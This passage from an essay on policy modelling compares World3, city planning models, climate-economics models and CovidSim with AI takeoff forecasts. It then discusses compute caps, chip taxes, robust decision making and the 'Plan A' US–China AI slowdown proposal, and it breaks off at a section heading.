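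*Thinking about the future* (1973), by Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex, found the same thing in the real models. It examined World3 one subsystem at a time, from resources and population to farming, capital and pollution. Adding continuing improvements in resource supply and pollution control postponed the collapse indefinitely. This shows that the modellers had put the pessimistic conclusion into the equations, just as the Sussex group then put in an optimistic one. It doesn't prove that technology will improve fast enough.

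Branderhorst (2020), a Harvard thesis whose author now publishes as Gaya Herrington, compared recent data with four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the book. Two scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the original resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes very rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The two hardly differ until about 2020, so the data could not show which was right. In 2021, some newspapers presented the work as a new discovery that society might collapse. Herrington complained in an article for Earth4All that the headlines were simplistic and that the warning dated from 1972.

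A good fit during the growth period is therefore weak evidence for a later collapse, because scenarios with and without a collapse all pass through that period. World3 has been most useful for showing that growth combined with delayed feedback can overshoot a limit. Its builders wanted more from it, but Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined their claims and two later modifications of the model, and concluded that the claims generally overstated how suitable it was as a policy tool.

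### City planning models

American planners had already tried something similar for single cities in the 1960s, when consultants and universities built computer models that divided a metropolitan area into districts and simulated where people would live, work and travel. San Francisco paid for a model of its housing market to compare renewal programmes, but its planners never used it regularly.

In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, which argued that such models had achieved none of the goals their builders set for them. He thought that for every purpose there was either a cheaper way to get the information or a more useful question to ask. Lee listed seven faults, and three of them closely match Levins' objections:

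- **Hungriness.** The models needed too much data. With 300 districts, for example, 20 facts about each make 6,000 numbers, and the journeys from every district to every other add 89,700 more.
- **Mechanicalness.** Rounding errors and the order in which the computer did its calculations could affect the results.
- **Complicatedness.** There were so many interactions between the parts that nobody could follow them.

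The other four are more specific to models built for clients. Lee accused the modellers of trying to copy a whole city and serve many purposes with one model (hypercomprehensiveness). He also said that the results were too coarse for the decisions planners had to make (grossness), and that the models cost too much (expensiveness). His last charge was that the equations did not behave as the modellers said they did (wrongheadedness). For instance, a modeller might claim to simulate how families choose a home when a limit on density in each district determined most of the outcome.

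Like planners, US government sponsors were dissatisfied with large models. In the 1970s, Orchard-Hays's *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively* described surveys in which sponsors complained that they couldn't make proper use of the large models that contractors delivered. A sponsor in that position can't tell whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, and will probably ignore it.

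Later assessments agree that some of the faults Lee listed have been fixed. Twenty years after the article, the German modeller Michael Wegener pointed to much better data, computers and theory, and to many groups with working models. Lee was still unconvinced. In 2014 Marco te Brömmelstroet and colleagues re-examined the seven faults and found that technical progress had not closed the gap between modellers and the planners who were supposed to use their work. Faster computers helped most with mechanicalness and expensiveness, which matter least for models of AI takeoff because these are already quick and cheap to run.

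The models that planners did use had narrower purposes. A traffic model that compares two routes for a road has to predict less than a model of a whole city's future, and planners can check its predictions by counting the cars when the road opens.

### Climate economics

Integrated assessment models of climate change combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. US policymakers used them mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Regulators used this estimate to decide whether rules that cut emissions were worth their cost. A government working group ran three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, and its central estimate was $21 a ton in 2010 and $33 in 2013. DICE, which Nordhaus built, has a core of about twenty equations. FUND is larger and calculates losses separately for regions and for sectors such as farming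 and forestry.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". His first target was the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. The standard formula is

R = δ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter δ reflects how much less people care about welfare merely because it comes later, and η reflects how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. Nordhaus matched market data with a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, argued on ethical grounds for a δ close to zero and set η to 1. If g is 2%, Nordhaus's rate is 5.5% and Stern's is about 2%. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is then worth about $5 today to Nordhaus and $138 to Stern. Largely for this reason, Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at around $20 or less and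 Stern put it above $200.

Better measurement can't settle that dispute, because δ and η are partly value judgements. The working group chose a middle rate of 3% without saying it was the right one.

Pindyck's other main target was the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. DICE used

L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where L is the fraction of output that remains after warming of T degrees. No economic theory implies this formula. Modellers choose π₁ and π₂ so that two to four degrees of warming costs a few per cent of output, in line with what most experts expect. Nordhaus cited a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for losses of 1–5% at four degrees, but the IPCC had got its figures from a survey of integrated assessment models. "Yes, it's a bit circular," Pindyck wrote.

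The problem arises when someone uses the function for much larger warming. If π₁ in the DICE formula is zero and π₂ is chosen so that three degrees costs 3% of output, six degrees costs 11%. A different formula suggested by the economist Martin Weitzman, exp(−βT²), gives 11.5% when fitted to the same point. The results agree because both formulas depend on the square of the temperature, so the agreement offers little reassurance. If T⁶ replaces T² in Weitzman's formula and it is fitted to the same point again, six degrees costs 86% of output. Levins would have recognised the reliance on T² as an error in the shared core.

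It is also unclear whether warming reduces the level of output or its growth rate. Pindyck cites studies of more than 130 countries in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates. If warming lowered growth from 2% to 1.8% a year, output after a century would be 18% lower than otherwise, and the loss would still be increasing.

He was more respectful towards the climate half of the models, though he saw a problem there too. Let λ₀ be the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks, such as changes in cloud and ice. With feedbacks of total strength f, the warming is

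λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

If λ₀ is 1.2 degrees, an f of 0.6 gives 3 degrees and an f of 0.8 gives 6. Pindyck thought f might be unknowable for the foreseeable future. Climate scientists have since made some progress by combining physical theory, satellite measurements and records of past climates, and in 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees for λ. Economists have no comparable theory or data for estimating the damage from six degrees of warming.

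Some economists replied that modellers could assign probability distributions to the uncertain parameters and run Monte Carlo simulations. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, answered that this "would buy us nothing". That is too strong for parameters whose range researchers can defend, but it is right about the damage function, because sampling π₂ changes the coefficient on the squared term and cannot change the exponent from two to six.

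In the same issue of the journal, John Weyant defended the models for what they had taught about the costs of different ways to cut emissions. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended their use in regulation, while accepting that the damage estimates needed a lot of work. Regulators have to make decisions, and if they leave the cost of emissions out of a calculation, they treat it as zero. A published model at least lets outsiders see the assumptions and argue for different ones.

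Pindyck agreed that emissions should have a price. He wanted experts to agree on plausible probabilities and sizes for a climate catastrophe, much as Cold War analysts had to do for nuclear war, and then to calculate how much avoiding one would be worth. This method also relies on guesses and needs a discount rate, but an official can see the most important guess immediately instead of having to find it inside a damage function. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he also accepted that the models can be valuable for teaching and for understanding how the climate and the economy interact.

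Later changes to the official estimate support his point that choices made outside the models could produce almost any number. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used higher discount rates, which gave between $1 and $7 a ton. In 2021 the Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage and set an interim figure of $51. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190, using a 2% discount rate and new damage research. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates, and in May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put a value on greenhouse gas emissions only where the law requires it. None of these changes was a response to a failed forecast, since most of the harm was decades away and could not yet be checked against predictions.

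### CovidSim

Epidemic models faced a much harder test within weeks. CovidSim, developed at Imperial College London from an earlier influenza model, simulates about 70 million people who live in households, go to school or work and infect one another. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group used it for a paper called Report 9, which compared measures such as isolating cases, quarantining households, closing schools and general social distancing. Report 9 estimated that up to half a million people would die in the UK without any measures. The University of Cambridge describes this estimate as one of the main reasons usually given for the lockdown that followed.

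A pocket calculator gives a similar estimate. If each case infects R₀ others at the start and nobody takes precautions, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

With an R₀ of 2.4, z is 0.88. In a population of 70 million with a death rate of 1%, that means about 615,000 deaths. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, likewise say that the report's main conclusions were not especially surprising. The report's model was detailed so that it could compare closing schools with quarantining households, which the formula can't do.

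Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, tested how much the model's results depended on guesses. They counted 940 inputs, but the Covid simulations did not use many of these, such as the vaccination settings. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in preliminary tests and kept the 19 that proved influential. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both assumed the same four measures, but the government introduced distancing and school closures at 60 new intensive care cases a week in one scenario and at 400 in the other. The scenario with the later response also had a slightly higher R₀.

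Judging by first-order Sobol indices, three inputs explained about half of the variance in deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolated, and the amount of contact that remained under social distancing. Interactions between inputs accounted for only 10–20%. A modeller who wanted a better forecast therefore needed to focus on only a few parameters, even though Levins might have rejected the model for having so many.

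Edeling and colleagues also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty. They compared the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of predicted deaths with the average relative spread of the inputs. The inputs averaged 0.195, while the figure for deaths was 0.61 in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second, so CovidSim roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first and doubled it in the second. This is less alarming than it sounds, because if deaths were simply the product of 19 independent factors, each with a relative spread of 0.195, the amplification would be about fivefold.

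A tripling still matters to someone making a decision. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the first scenario, while the average across the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. In the second scenario, the run with standard values took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, but runs with other plausible values took under 200, so a minister who saw only the standard run would have thought there was plenty of time.

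Even these wide ranges didn't capture the real death toll well, because Edeling and colleagues kept R₀ and the intervention thresholds fixed within each scenario. Rice and colleagues found that an R₀ between 3.0 and 3.5, with an earlier start to the epidemic, reproduced the British death toll. They accepted that changing other parameters could also have fitted the data, and they had the benefit of hindsight.

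The same rerun drew attention to a result in Report 9 that few people had noticed. In the simulations, adding school closures to isolation, quarantine and distancing for the over-70s increased total deaths. The closures suppressed the first wave but left more people susceptible when the measures ended, so a later wave reached the elderly. This result depends on measures ending before most people are immune, and the simulations had no vaccine. That assumption was reasonable in March 2020, but Britain began vaccinating that December, which turned delaying infections from a doubtful benefit into a very large one.

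Modellers knew about many of these limits. In an early planning note, SPI-M-O, the government's epidemic modelling group, described its results as scenarios and said that meaningful forecasts were not yet possible, partly because nobody knew how people's contacts would change. Giving up 80% of leisure activities would not necessarily cut the infections from leisure by 80%. This relationship was close to the parameter that Edeling and colleagues later found so influential. How contacts would change was a question for behavioural scientists, but a co-chair of the modelling group described its links with the government's behavioural advisers as "non-existent initially" (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a volume of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report).

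The group corrected its numbers quickly. The highest R₀ in Report 9, published on 16 March, was 2.6. A 25 March consensus paper by SPI-M-O (2020) used 2.8 for its reasonable worst case, with cases doubling every 3.3 days. Ferguson later estimated the mid-March doubling time at 3.7 to 4.2 days. Over two weeks, cases grow 19-fold if they double every 3.3 days and tenfold if they double every 4.2 days.

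Waiting for several models to agree delayed the official estimate of Covid-19's death rate. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson complained that government advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before confirming a finding. His group published its first estimate of the death rate on 11 February 2020, but SPI-M-O did not report a consensus estimate until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in those 19 days. Checking whether independent models agree, as Levins proposed, is a good guard against error, but officials in an emergency have to decide how long to wait for that agreement.

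*When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that extra detail in epidemic models adds little for setting policy. It compares a simple model with versions that add parameters for how infectious people are at different stages of infection. The curves from the detailed versions differed more from one another than their average differed from the simple model's curve. This is a good argument against adding detail that nobody can measure, but the paper's models are far smaller than CovidSim and can't compare closing schools with closing offices.

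Even with better data, judging policy afterwards still required models, because nobody can observe the effect of a policy that a government didn't adopt. The Inquiry found that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that this figure also came from modelling.

### How the AI models compare

Three things help explain why some of these models were more useful than others: whether there were past data to fit, whether feedback arrived in time to correct errors, and whether any part of the model rested on settled theory. The table separates AI forecasts up to the Automated Coder (AC) from forecasts of the takeoff that follows, because they differ on all three.

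| Model | Past data to fit | Time until feedback | Settled theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Growth since 1900, but no global collapse | Decades | Little beyond simple accounting |
| City models | Censuses and traffic counts | Years to decades | Some, for travel and land prices |
| Climate economics | Good for climate, poor for damage from large warming | Decades | Physics of the climate |
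| CovidSim | Earlier epidemics and the first weeks of this one | Days to weeks | How infections spread from person to person |
| AI models, up to the AC | Several years of compute, software and benchmark trends; a short record of coding uplift | Months | Chip costs and simple accounting |
| AI models, takeoff | None from a takeoff | Possibly too late | None for AI research without people |

AI modellers have much more data than Forrester did. They can measure the compute in training runs, the price of chips and, with more difficulty, how much AI helps programmers. Their short-term forecasts also have the same basic form as early epidemic forecasts, in which a quantity doubles at a measurable rate until it reaches a threshold. But takeoff forecasts share World3's weakness, because models with very different accelerations can fit the same years of steady growth, as World3 scenarios with and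 without a collapse did.

Measured in doublings, AI modellers currently have slightly more time to correct an error than epidemiologists had during Covid. Feedback takes more days for AI, but doublings are a fairer measure. SPI-M-O raised its R₀ nine days after Report 9, and cases doubled two or three times in that period. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, uplift minus 1 doubled only about once during METR's second experiment. AI modellers would lose this advantage during a takeoff. If the doubling time fell to one month, uplift minus 1 would grow 64-fold during a six-month study. Epidemiologists could also learn from countries where the virus had spread earlier, whereas AI modellers have no earlier takeoff to learn from.

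Of the recent cases, AI models have the least theory behind them. The closest parallel to Pindyck's damage function is GATE's task-automation function, which converts effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. No theory implies that this function is a straight line, and the line extends many orders of magnitude beyond any system yet trained. Its one advantage over the damage function is that each larger training run tests a bit more of the line, whereas economists can't observe a world six degrees warmer until it is too late to avoid it.

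GATE has the same discount-rate problem, because its planner uses the same kind of η to weigh present against future consumption. Two governments that agreed on every fact about AI could use GATE to estimate the cost of a cap on training runs and still get different answers if they chose different values of η. This criticism doesn't apply to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts dates and doesn't add up welfare.

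The CovidSim results point to a gap in both GATE and the AI Futures Model. Two of the three inputs that mattered most in CovidSim described how people behaved once measures were in place. For a limit on compute, the equivalent inputs would be how many companies comply, how many move their training abroad and how hard they look for more efficient algorithms. Nobody in GATE can evade a cap, and users of the AI Futures Model enter the reduction in compute directly. A government has to estimate that reduction before it can work out what a law would achieve.

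## Comparing policies with an uncertain model

Officials have to choose between policies, which rarely requires knowing the exact year in which AI will automate coding. An error in a model changes their choice only if it affects the estimated results of some policies more than others. A government that distrusts a model's forecast may therefore still be able to use the model to compare policies.

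### Four uses of a model

A modeller could help a minister considering limits on compute in at least four ways, some of which require better knowledge of the parameters than others.

| Use | Example of a question | Knowledge of parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a date | When will the Automated Coder (AC) arrive? | Good estimates of every parameter that strongly affects the date |
| Ranking policies | Does a cap on training runs slow AI more than a tax on chips? | Good estimates of the parameters that affect the policies differently |
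| Finding the conditions under which a policy fails | How fast would AI have to progress for a new rule to come too late? | Plausible ranges |
| Choosing what to monitor | Which measurement would be most likely to change the decision? | Plausible ranges, and at least one influential quantity that somebody can measure in time |

Ranking policies also requires a measure of success, which has to come from outside the model, as the dispute over discount rates and the social cost of carbon showed. Even when people agree on a measure, the ranking can depend on a parameter whose value nobody knows.

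### Caps, taxes and subsidies in GATE

GATE's cap on training runs is a good example. A law can limit the number of operations in a training run, but it can't stop algorithms from improving. Take a permanent cap of 10²⁸ operations. With GATE's default values, AI starts to automate new tasks at an effective compute of about 10^30.5 and can do everything at 10^36.5. If algorithms can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, which is the default ceiling, the largest legal training run eventually reaches 10³². AI then covers a quarter of the distance to full automation. If the ceiling is 100 million, the top of GATE's range, the largest legal run reaches 10³⁶ and AI covers 92% of the distance. (Both figures leave out the boost from extra inference.)

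So a fixed cap could stop most automation or hardly any, depending on a ceiling researchers can only guess at. A cap that fell as algorithms improved would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to keep measuring algorithmic progress to set it.

A tax on chips has a smaller and more predictable effect. If the tax raises the price by 25% and companies keep their budgets the same, they buy 20% fewer chips. If training compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the initial rate in METR's eight-parameter model, a one-time 20% reduction sets companies back by just under three months. A government that wanted to slow growth for longer would have to keep raising the tax.

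In GATE's basic version, a subsidy for AI research can't improve on the planner's choice. A subsidy can help only if the user turns on the add-on for underinvestment in research, so GATE's results on subsidies depend heavily on that setting.

### A tenfold cut in compute

The AI Futures Project started simulating training runs to study a plan for slowing AI down. Earlier versions of its model multiplied all the training compute a company had accumulated by its current software efficiency. That works badly when a law takes away nine tenths of the company's chips. If the modeller cuts the accumulated compute tenfold, the company's best AI system instantly gets worse in the model, even though the company would still have the system it had already trained. If the modeller leaves the accumulated compute alone, the model applies each new algorithm to training runs that ended years ago, and the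 cut has too little effect.

The remedy is to count each operation at the software efficiency of the moment when the company performs it:

dE/dt = S × P

Here E is the effective compute behind the leading system, S is software efficiency and P is the number of training operations per year. After a cut, the company keeps its best system but improves it more slowly.

Suppose the law reduces compute for experiments, automated researchers and training by a factor of k. Let ε describe how strongly research effort depends on compute, so that effort falls by a factor of k^ε. As before, β sets how much harder software progress becomes as software improves. Once growth rates have settled, the company takes N times as long to get from one level of capability to another, where

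N = k^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

If β is very large, software barely improves and progress slows by the full factor k. If β is close to zero, progress slows only as much as research effort does. The modellers' interviews and surveys suggest that ten times more compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which makes ε about 0.4. A tenfold cut then slows progress 5-fold if β is 1 and 6.3-fold if β is 2. Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model gave a median slowdown of about 6-fold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

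The formula does not include the compute needed for full automation or the capability of an AC, so two forecasters who disagree by a decade about dates can still agree about the slowdown. But it measures the slowdown relative to compute held at its level before the cut, and the slowdown would be larger relative to continued growth. The formula also gives only a ratio, so the length of the slowed takeoff depends on how long it would otherwise have taken. A sixfold slowdown turns a one-year takeoff into six years and a three-month takeoff into 18 months.

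The uncertain dates also matter when a government decides when to act, because the time gained by freezing compute growth depends on how far away the AC is. With one set of Kokotajlo's parameters, the AC arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the AC arrives in 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the AC arrives in March 2031, a delay of only about a year, though the takeoff that follows still lengthens to about four years.

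### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the plan that prompted this work, in July 2026. It is a detailed scenario with supplements on verification, economics and takeoff. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but does not expect governments to adopt it. It predicts what would happen if they did, so the scenario is a conditional forecast, like a run of GATE with a policy switched on.

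*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability until AI matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. After that, they pause and use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend.

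The length of the pause depends partly on the model. A government could cheat by secretly training AI on the missing 1.5% of chips. The project calculates that this would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, assuming a secret program has at most about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The slowdown formula gives a rough check. If a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, a thirtyfold cut slows it about 14-fold, with an 80% interval of 6 to 22. A secret program would then need 6 to 22 years to make the progress that takes one year at the old level of compute. At the low end, a program that starts in 2029 could make that progress by 2035.

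The project estimates only about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, but about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or becomes much weaker by then. The greater danger to the plan is therefore political, and the AI Futures Model has no equations for politics. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, as a reason not to plan on a very long pause.

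In their November update, the forecasters gave 2027 as the likely year for AI that can do all AI research without people. If that is right, a deal in 2029 would come after the point when the scenario's authors most wanted governments to be in control.

Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, criticised the plan on broader grounds. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes him at length, he thinks the scenario stacks disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet" and then recommends risky measures on that basis. He doubts that AI will spread through the economy so quickly or that real GDP will grow by 50% in 2032. He would rather societies handle AI by trial and error, as they usually do with new technology, except for a few risks such as biological weapons.

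The project replied that its plan gives companies and governments ten more years of trial and error, with the results open to everyone. It also objected that Krier asserted many of his economic claims without engaging with its arguments for fast growth.

Krier is right that a chain of assumptions quickly becomes improbable. If five independent assumptions each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 17%. But the plan doesn't depend on all of its economic forecast. In the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year. If it grew by 5% a year instead, the payments to citizens would be much smaller, but inspectors could still count chips. Slow AI progress would weaken the case for the plan more, because governments would have accepted intrusive controls to prevent something that was still far off.

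He also complained that scenarios mix descriptions, predictions and recommendations. The project conceded that it would have liked to do better, and pointed to a supplement that lists its assumptions. Without the supplement, readers can't easily tell whether the project expects the two presidents to make a wise decision or only hopes they will.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects more specifically that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese method that lets AI keep learning after its release. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees. The paper adds that treaties normally exist to narrow this kind of bargaining. Each country could also destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own by doing so. In a dispute about dangerous AI, both governments would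 depend on experts who disagree, with no equivalent of the radar that can show missiles are in the air.

One of the scenario's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought the plan was better than the present situation. That is a fair reply to someone choosing between plans. But how long the deal lasts must depend heavily on how governments settle disputes, and while the plan leaves that out, the 50% estimate can't be much better than a guess.

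### A model of the political response

A 2026 model tries to represent the politics of slowing or pausing AI using system dynamics, the method Forrester applied to the world economy. In the model, better AI causes harm and fear, these produce public anger, and the anger leads to regulation that holds AI back. Lobbying weakens this response and activism strengthens it.

The modellers' smallest version shows when regulation can stop a process that feeds on itself. Its behaviour matches two simple equations, with C for AI capability and L for the strength of the limits on it:

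dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

In the model, capability grows each year by a times its lead over the limits, and governments tighten the limits by b times the same lead. The lead shrinks if b is greater than a. With a starting lead of 1 unit and an a of 0.5, capability rises by 5 units before levelling off if b is 0.6, but by only 1 unit if b is 1. If b is 0.4, capability never levels off. The modellers concluded that a law requiring companies to be open about incidents could matter more than it seems, because it would shorten the time before governments react.

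That conclusion is plausible, and this model includes political pressures that GATE leaves out. However, most of its quantities run from 0 to 1 with no obvious way to measure them, which is the vagueness Levins complained about. The modellers also revised the model's logic whenever it gave results they found implausible. Such revision can expose confused reasoning, but it means a plausible result is no evidence for the model. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis.

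### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas identified a general problem with using a model to compare policies. A model's parameters often summarise how people behaved under past policies. A new policy gives people a reason to behave differently, which changes the parameters.

The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment:

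unemployment = normal rate − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and everyone expects prices to rise by 2% a year. If inflation turns out to be 5%, unemployment falls 1.5 percentage points below its normal rate. A government might keep inflation at 5% to preserve those jobs. But workers and firms soon expect 5% and allow for it when they agree on wages, and unemployment returns to normal. An economist who had estimated the relationship while expectations stayed at 2% would have predicted a permanent fall in unemployment.

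The same thing could happen with limits on compute. Suppose a company uses 50 units of chips for research and 50 to serve customers, and a law cuts its total to 50. A modeller who keeps the shares fixed predicts that chips for research will fall to 25. The company could instead stop serving customers and keep all 50 for research. It probably wouldn't go that far, because it would lose its revenue, but it chose the equal split before the law and could change it afterwards. The sixfold slowdown above assumes that the law reduces all the compute for AI development tenfold. To achieve that, regulators would have to control how companies use chips as well as how many they have.

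Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints and work out how they would respond to each policy. GATE does this for its planner, which replans when a user adds a tax or a cap. The AI Futures Model doesn't, because users enter future supplies of chips and staff directly. GATE is better on this point, but its planner has no rivals, so it can't respond in the ways governments worry about most.

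A simple contest shows what is missing. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each company's chance of winning is its share of all the chips the two have bought:

chance of winning = own chips / (own chips + rival's chips)

If chips cost 1 each and neither company can gain by changing its plan, each buys 25. A planner who owned both companies would buy almost none, because one of them would win the prize anyway. If the first company's government doubles the price of chips with a tax, that company buys 11 and its rival abroad buys 22, so the first company's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If both governments impose the tax, each company buys 12.5 and their chances stay equal.

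The tax therefore reduces the number of chips by a third if one country adopts it and by half if both do. Only a model with rivals can show this difference, or why the first government might refuse to act alone. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that Plan A replaces a system of many competing actors with something modelled "as a point mass". The scenario does include rival governments, but their behaviour was decided by judgement.

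### Robust decision making

Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, proposed a different way to use uncertain models in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). Bankes thought that when modellers can't build one model that reliably stands in for the real system, they should run many versions to find out what follows from different guesses. He developed the idea further with Robert Lempert and Steven Popper in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The resulting method, robust decision making, looks for a policy that does acceptably across many possible futures. The usual steps are:

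1. List the available policies, the uncertain quantities, one or more models that link them, and the measures of success.
2. Run every policy with many combinations of assumptions.
3. Calculate each policy's regret in every run, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
4. Find the conditions under which a promising policy does badly.
5. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, often by letting it adapt to new information, and run the models again.
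6. Ask how probable the remaining bad conditions would have to be to justify a different choice.

The method considers probabilities last, when it may be enough to know whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Lempert, Popper and Bankes tested the method on economic growth and pollution over a century. They found that a fixed target for cutting pollution did badly in some futures, while a target that governments could relax if the costs became too high did well in many more.

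The uplift formula introduced earlier is simple enough for a worked example. The table gives the number of months until the AC arrives, at an uplift of 20, for three values of present uplift and three doubling times.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of 3.5 months | Doubling time of 5 months | Doubling time of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

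Suppose a government can choose between a thorough rule that takes 24 months to prepare and a quick rule that takes 12. The thorough rule is ready before the AC in three of the nine cases, and the quick rule in eight.

The table also shows that the quick rule comes too late only if uplift is high and rising fast. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it fails if present uplift is above 2.8. The thorough rule fails much more easily. With a doubling time of 5 months, it fails unless present uplift is below 1.7, and Kokotajlo's estimate is 2.

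To calculate regret, the government has to decide how much each rule is worth. In this example, which uses invented values, the thorough rule is worth 100 and the quick rule 60 if they arrive before the AC, and nothing otherwise. A third option is to introduce the quick rule after 12 months and replace it with the thorough one after 24, which lowers the value by 10.

| Time until the AC | Cases | Regret of thorough rule | Regret of quick rule | Regret of both in stages |
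|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 24 months | 3 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 12 to 24 months | 5 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Less than 12 months | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Acting in stages is never the best choice in hindsight, but its regret is at most 10. A government that mainly wants to avoid a serious mistake should act in stages.

The thorough rule arrives in time in three of the nine cases, but this does not mean it has a one-third chance of doing so, because the fraction depends on which values the modeller chose to include. Adding a row for a present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, gives waits of 31, 44 and 71 months. The thorough rule then arrives in time in six of twelve cases, without any new evidence about AI. Some combinations are also more plausible than others. The surveys at Anthropic pointed to high uplift and fast growth together, so the bottom left corner of the table may deserve more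 weight than the bottom right.

The last step uses probabilities, but it doesn't require a full distribution over when the AC will arrive. With the values above, staging beats the quick rule on average only if the chance that the AC is more than 24 months away exceeds 25%. The thorough rule alone beats the quick rule only if that chance is more than 60% of the chance that the AC is more than 12 months away. For example, an official who thinks the AC is 90% likely to be more than 12 months away should prefer the thorough rule to the quick one only if she thinks it is more than 54% likely to be more than 24 months away.

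Robust decision making doesn't remove structural errors. All the cases above use the same formula and the same threshold, and none includes a sudden acceleration. Bankes and his colleagues wanted modellers to vary the equations too, but modellers can still only generate futures from equations that somebody has thought of.

### Resilience and narrative scenarios

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should not depend on forecasts of takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt even very useful inventions. They recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm and recover from it whatever form AI takes. Measures include stronger computer security, protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of accidents. They oppose policies that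 let only a few organisations build powerful AI, partly because everyone would then depend on those few not to fail. In a separate essay, they argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

The AI Futures Project replied that its main disagreement with them is about self-improvement. It expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome the limits their forecast depends on. Past data on how quickly companies adopted earlier technologies can't settle whether this will happen.

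Resilience does well under robust decision making, because better computer security is useful whether the AC arrives in nine months or never. Limits on compute, by contrast, are costly if the danger is distant. But resilience measures take time. If hospitals need five years to replace their vulnerable software, the AC arrives first in every case in the table. To decide which measures to start with, a government that prefers resilience still needs at least a rough idea of how much time it has.

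Governments can also plan without a numerical model. The UK Government Office for Science described five possible futures for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it disappoints. The futures differ in AI's capability and safety, who controls it, how widely people use it, and international relations. An official can test a policy by asking how it would fare in each. This method can take account of diplomacy and public opinion, but it covers few of the possible outcomes. If each of five uncertainties had three settings, there would be 243 combinations, and five futures would cover only five of them.

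The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test whether a proposal makes sense. It thinks most AI policies turn out not to make sense when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of how they succeed. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) called for rival scenarios because nobody had publicly worked through other proposals in similar depth. Until somebody does, any ranking of Plan A against them is uneven, because the other plans' difficulties remain hidden.

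A story can also show that the modellers left out an option. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario asked why the US government doesn't take over the AI companies, which might be popular with voters who distrust the companies. Running the AI Futures Model with other parameter values would not have revealed that this option was missing.

### A limit on the pace of progress

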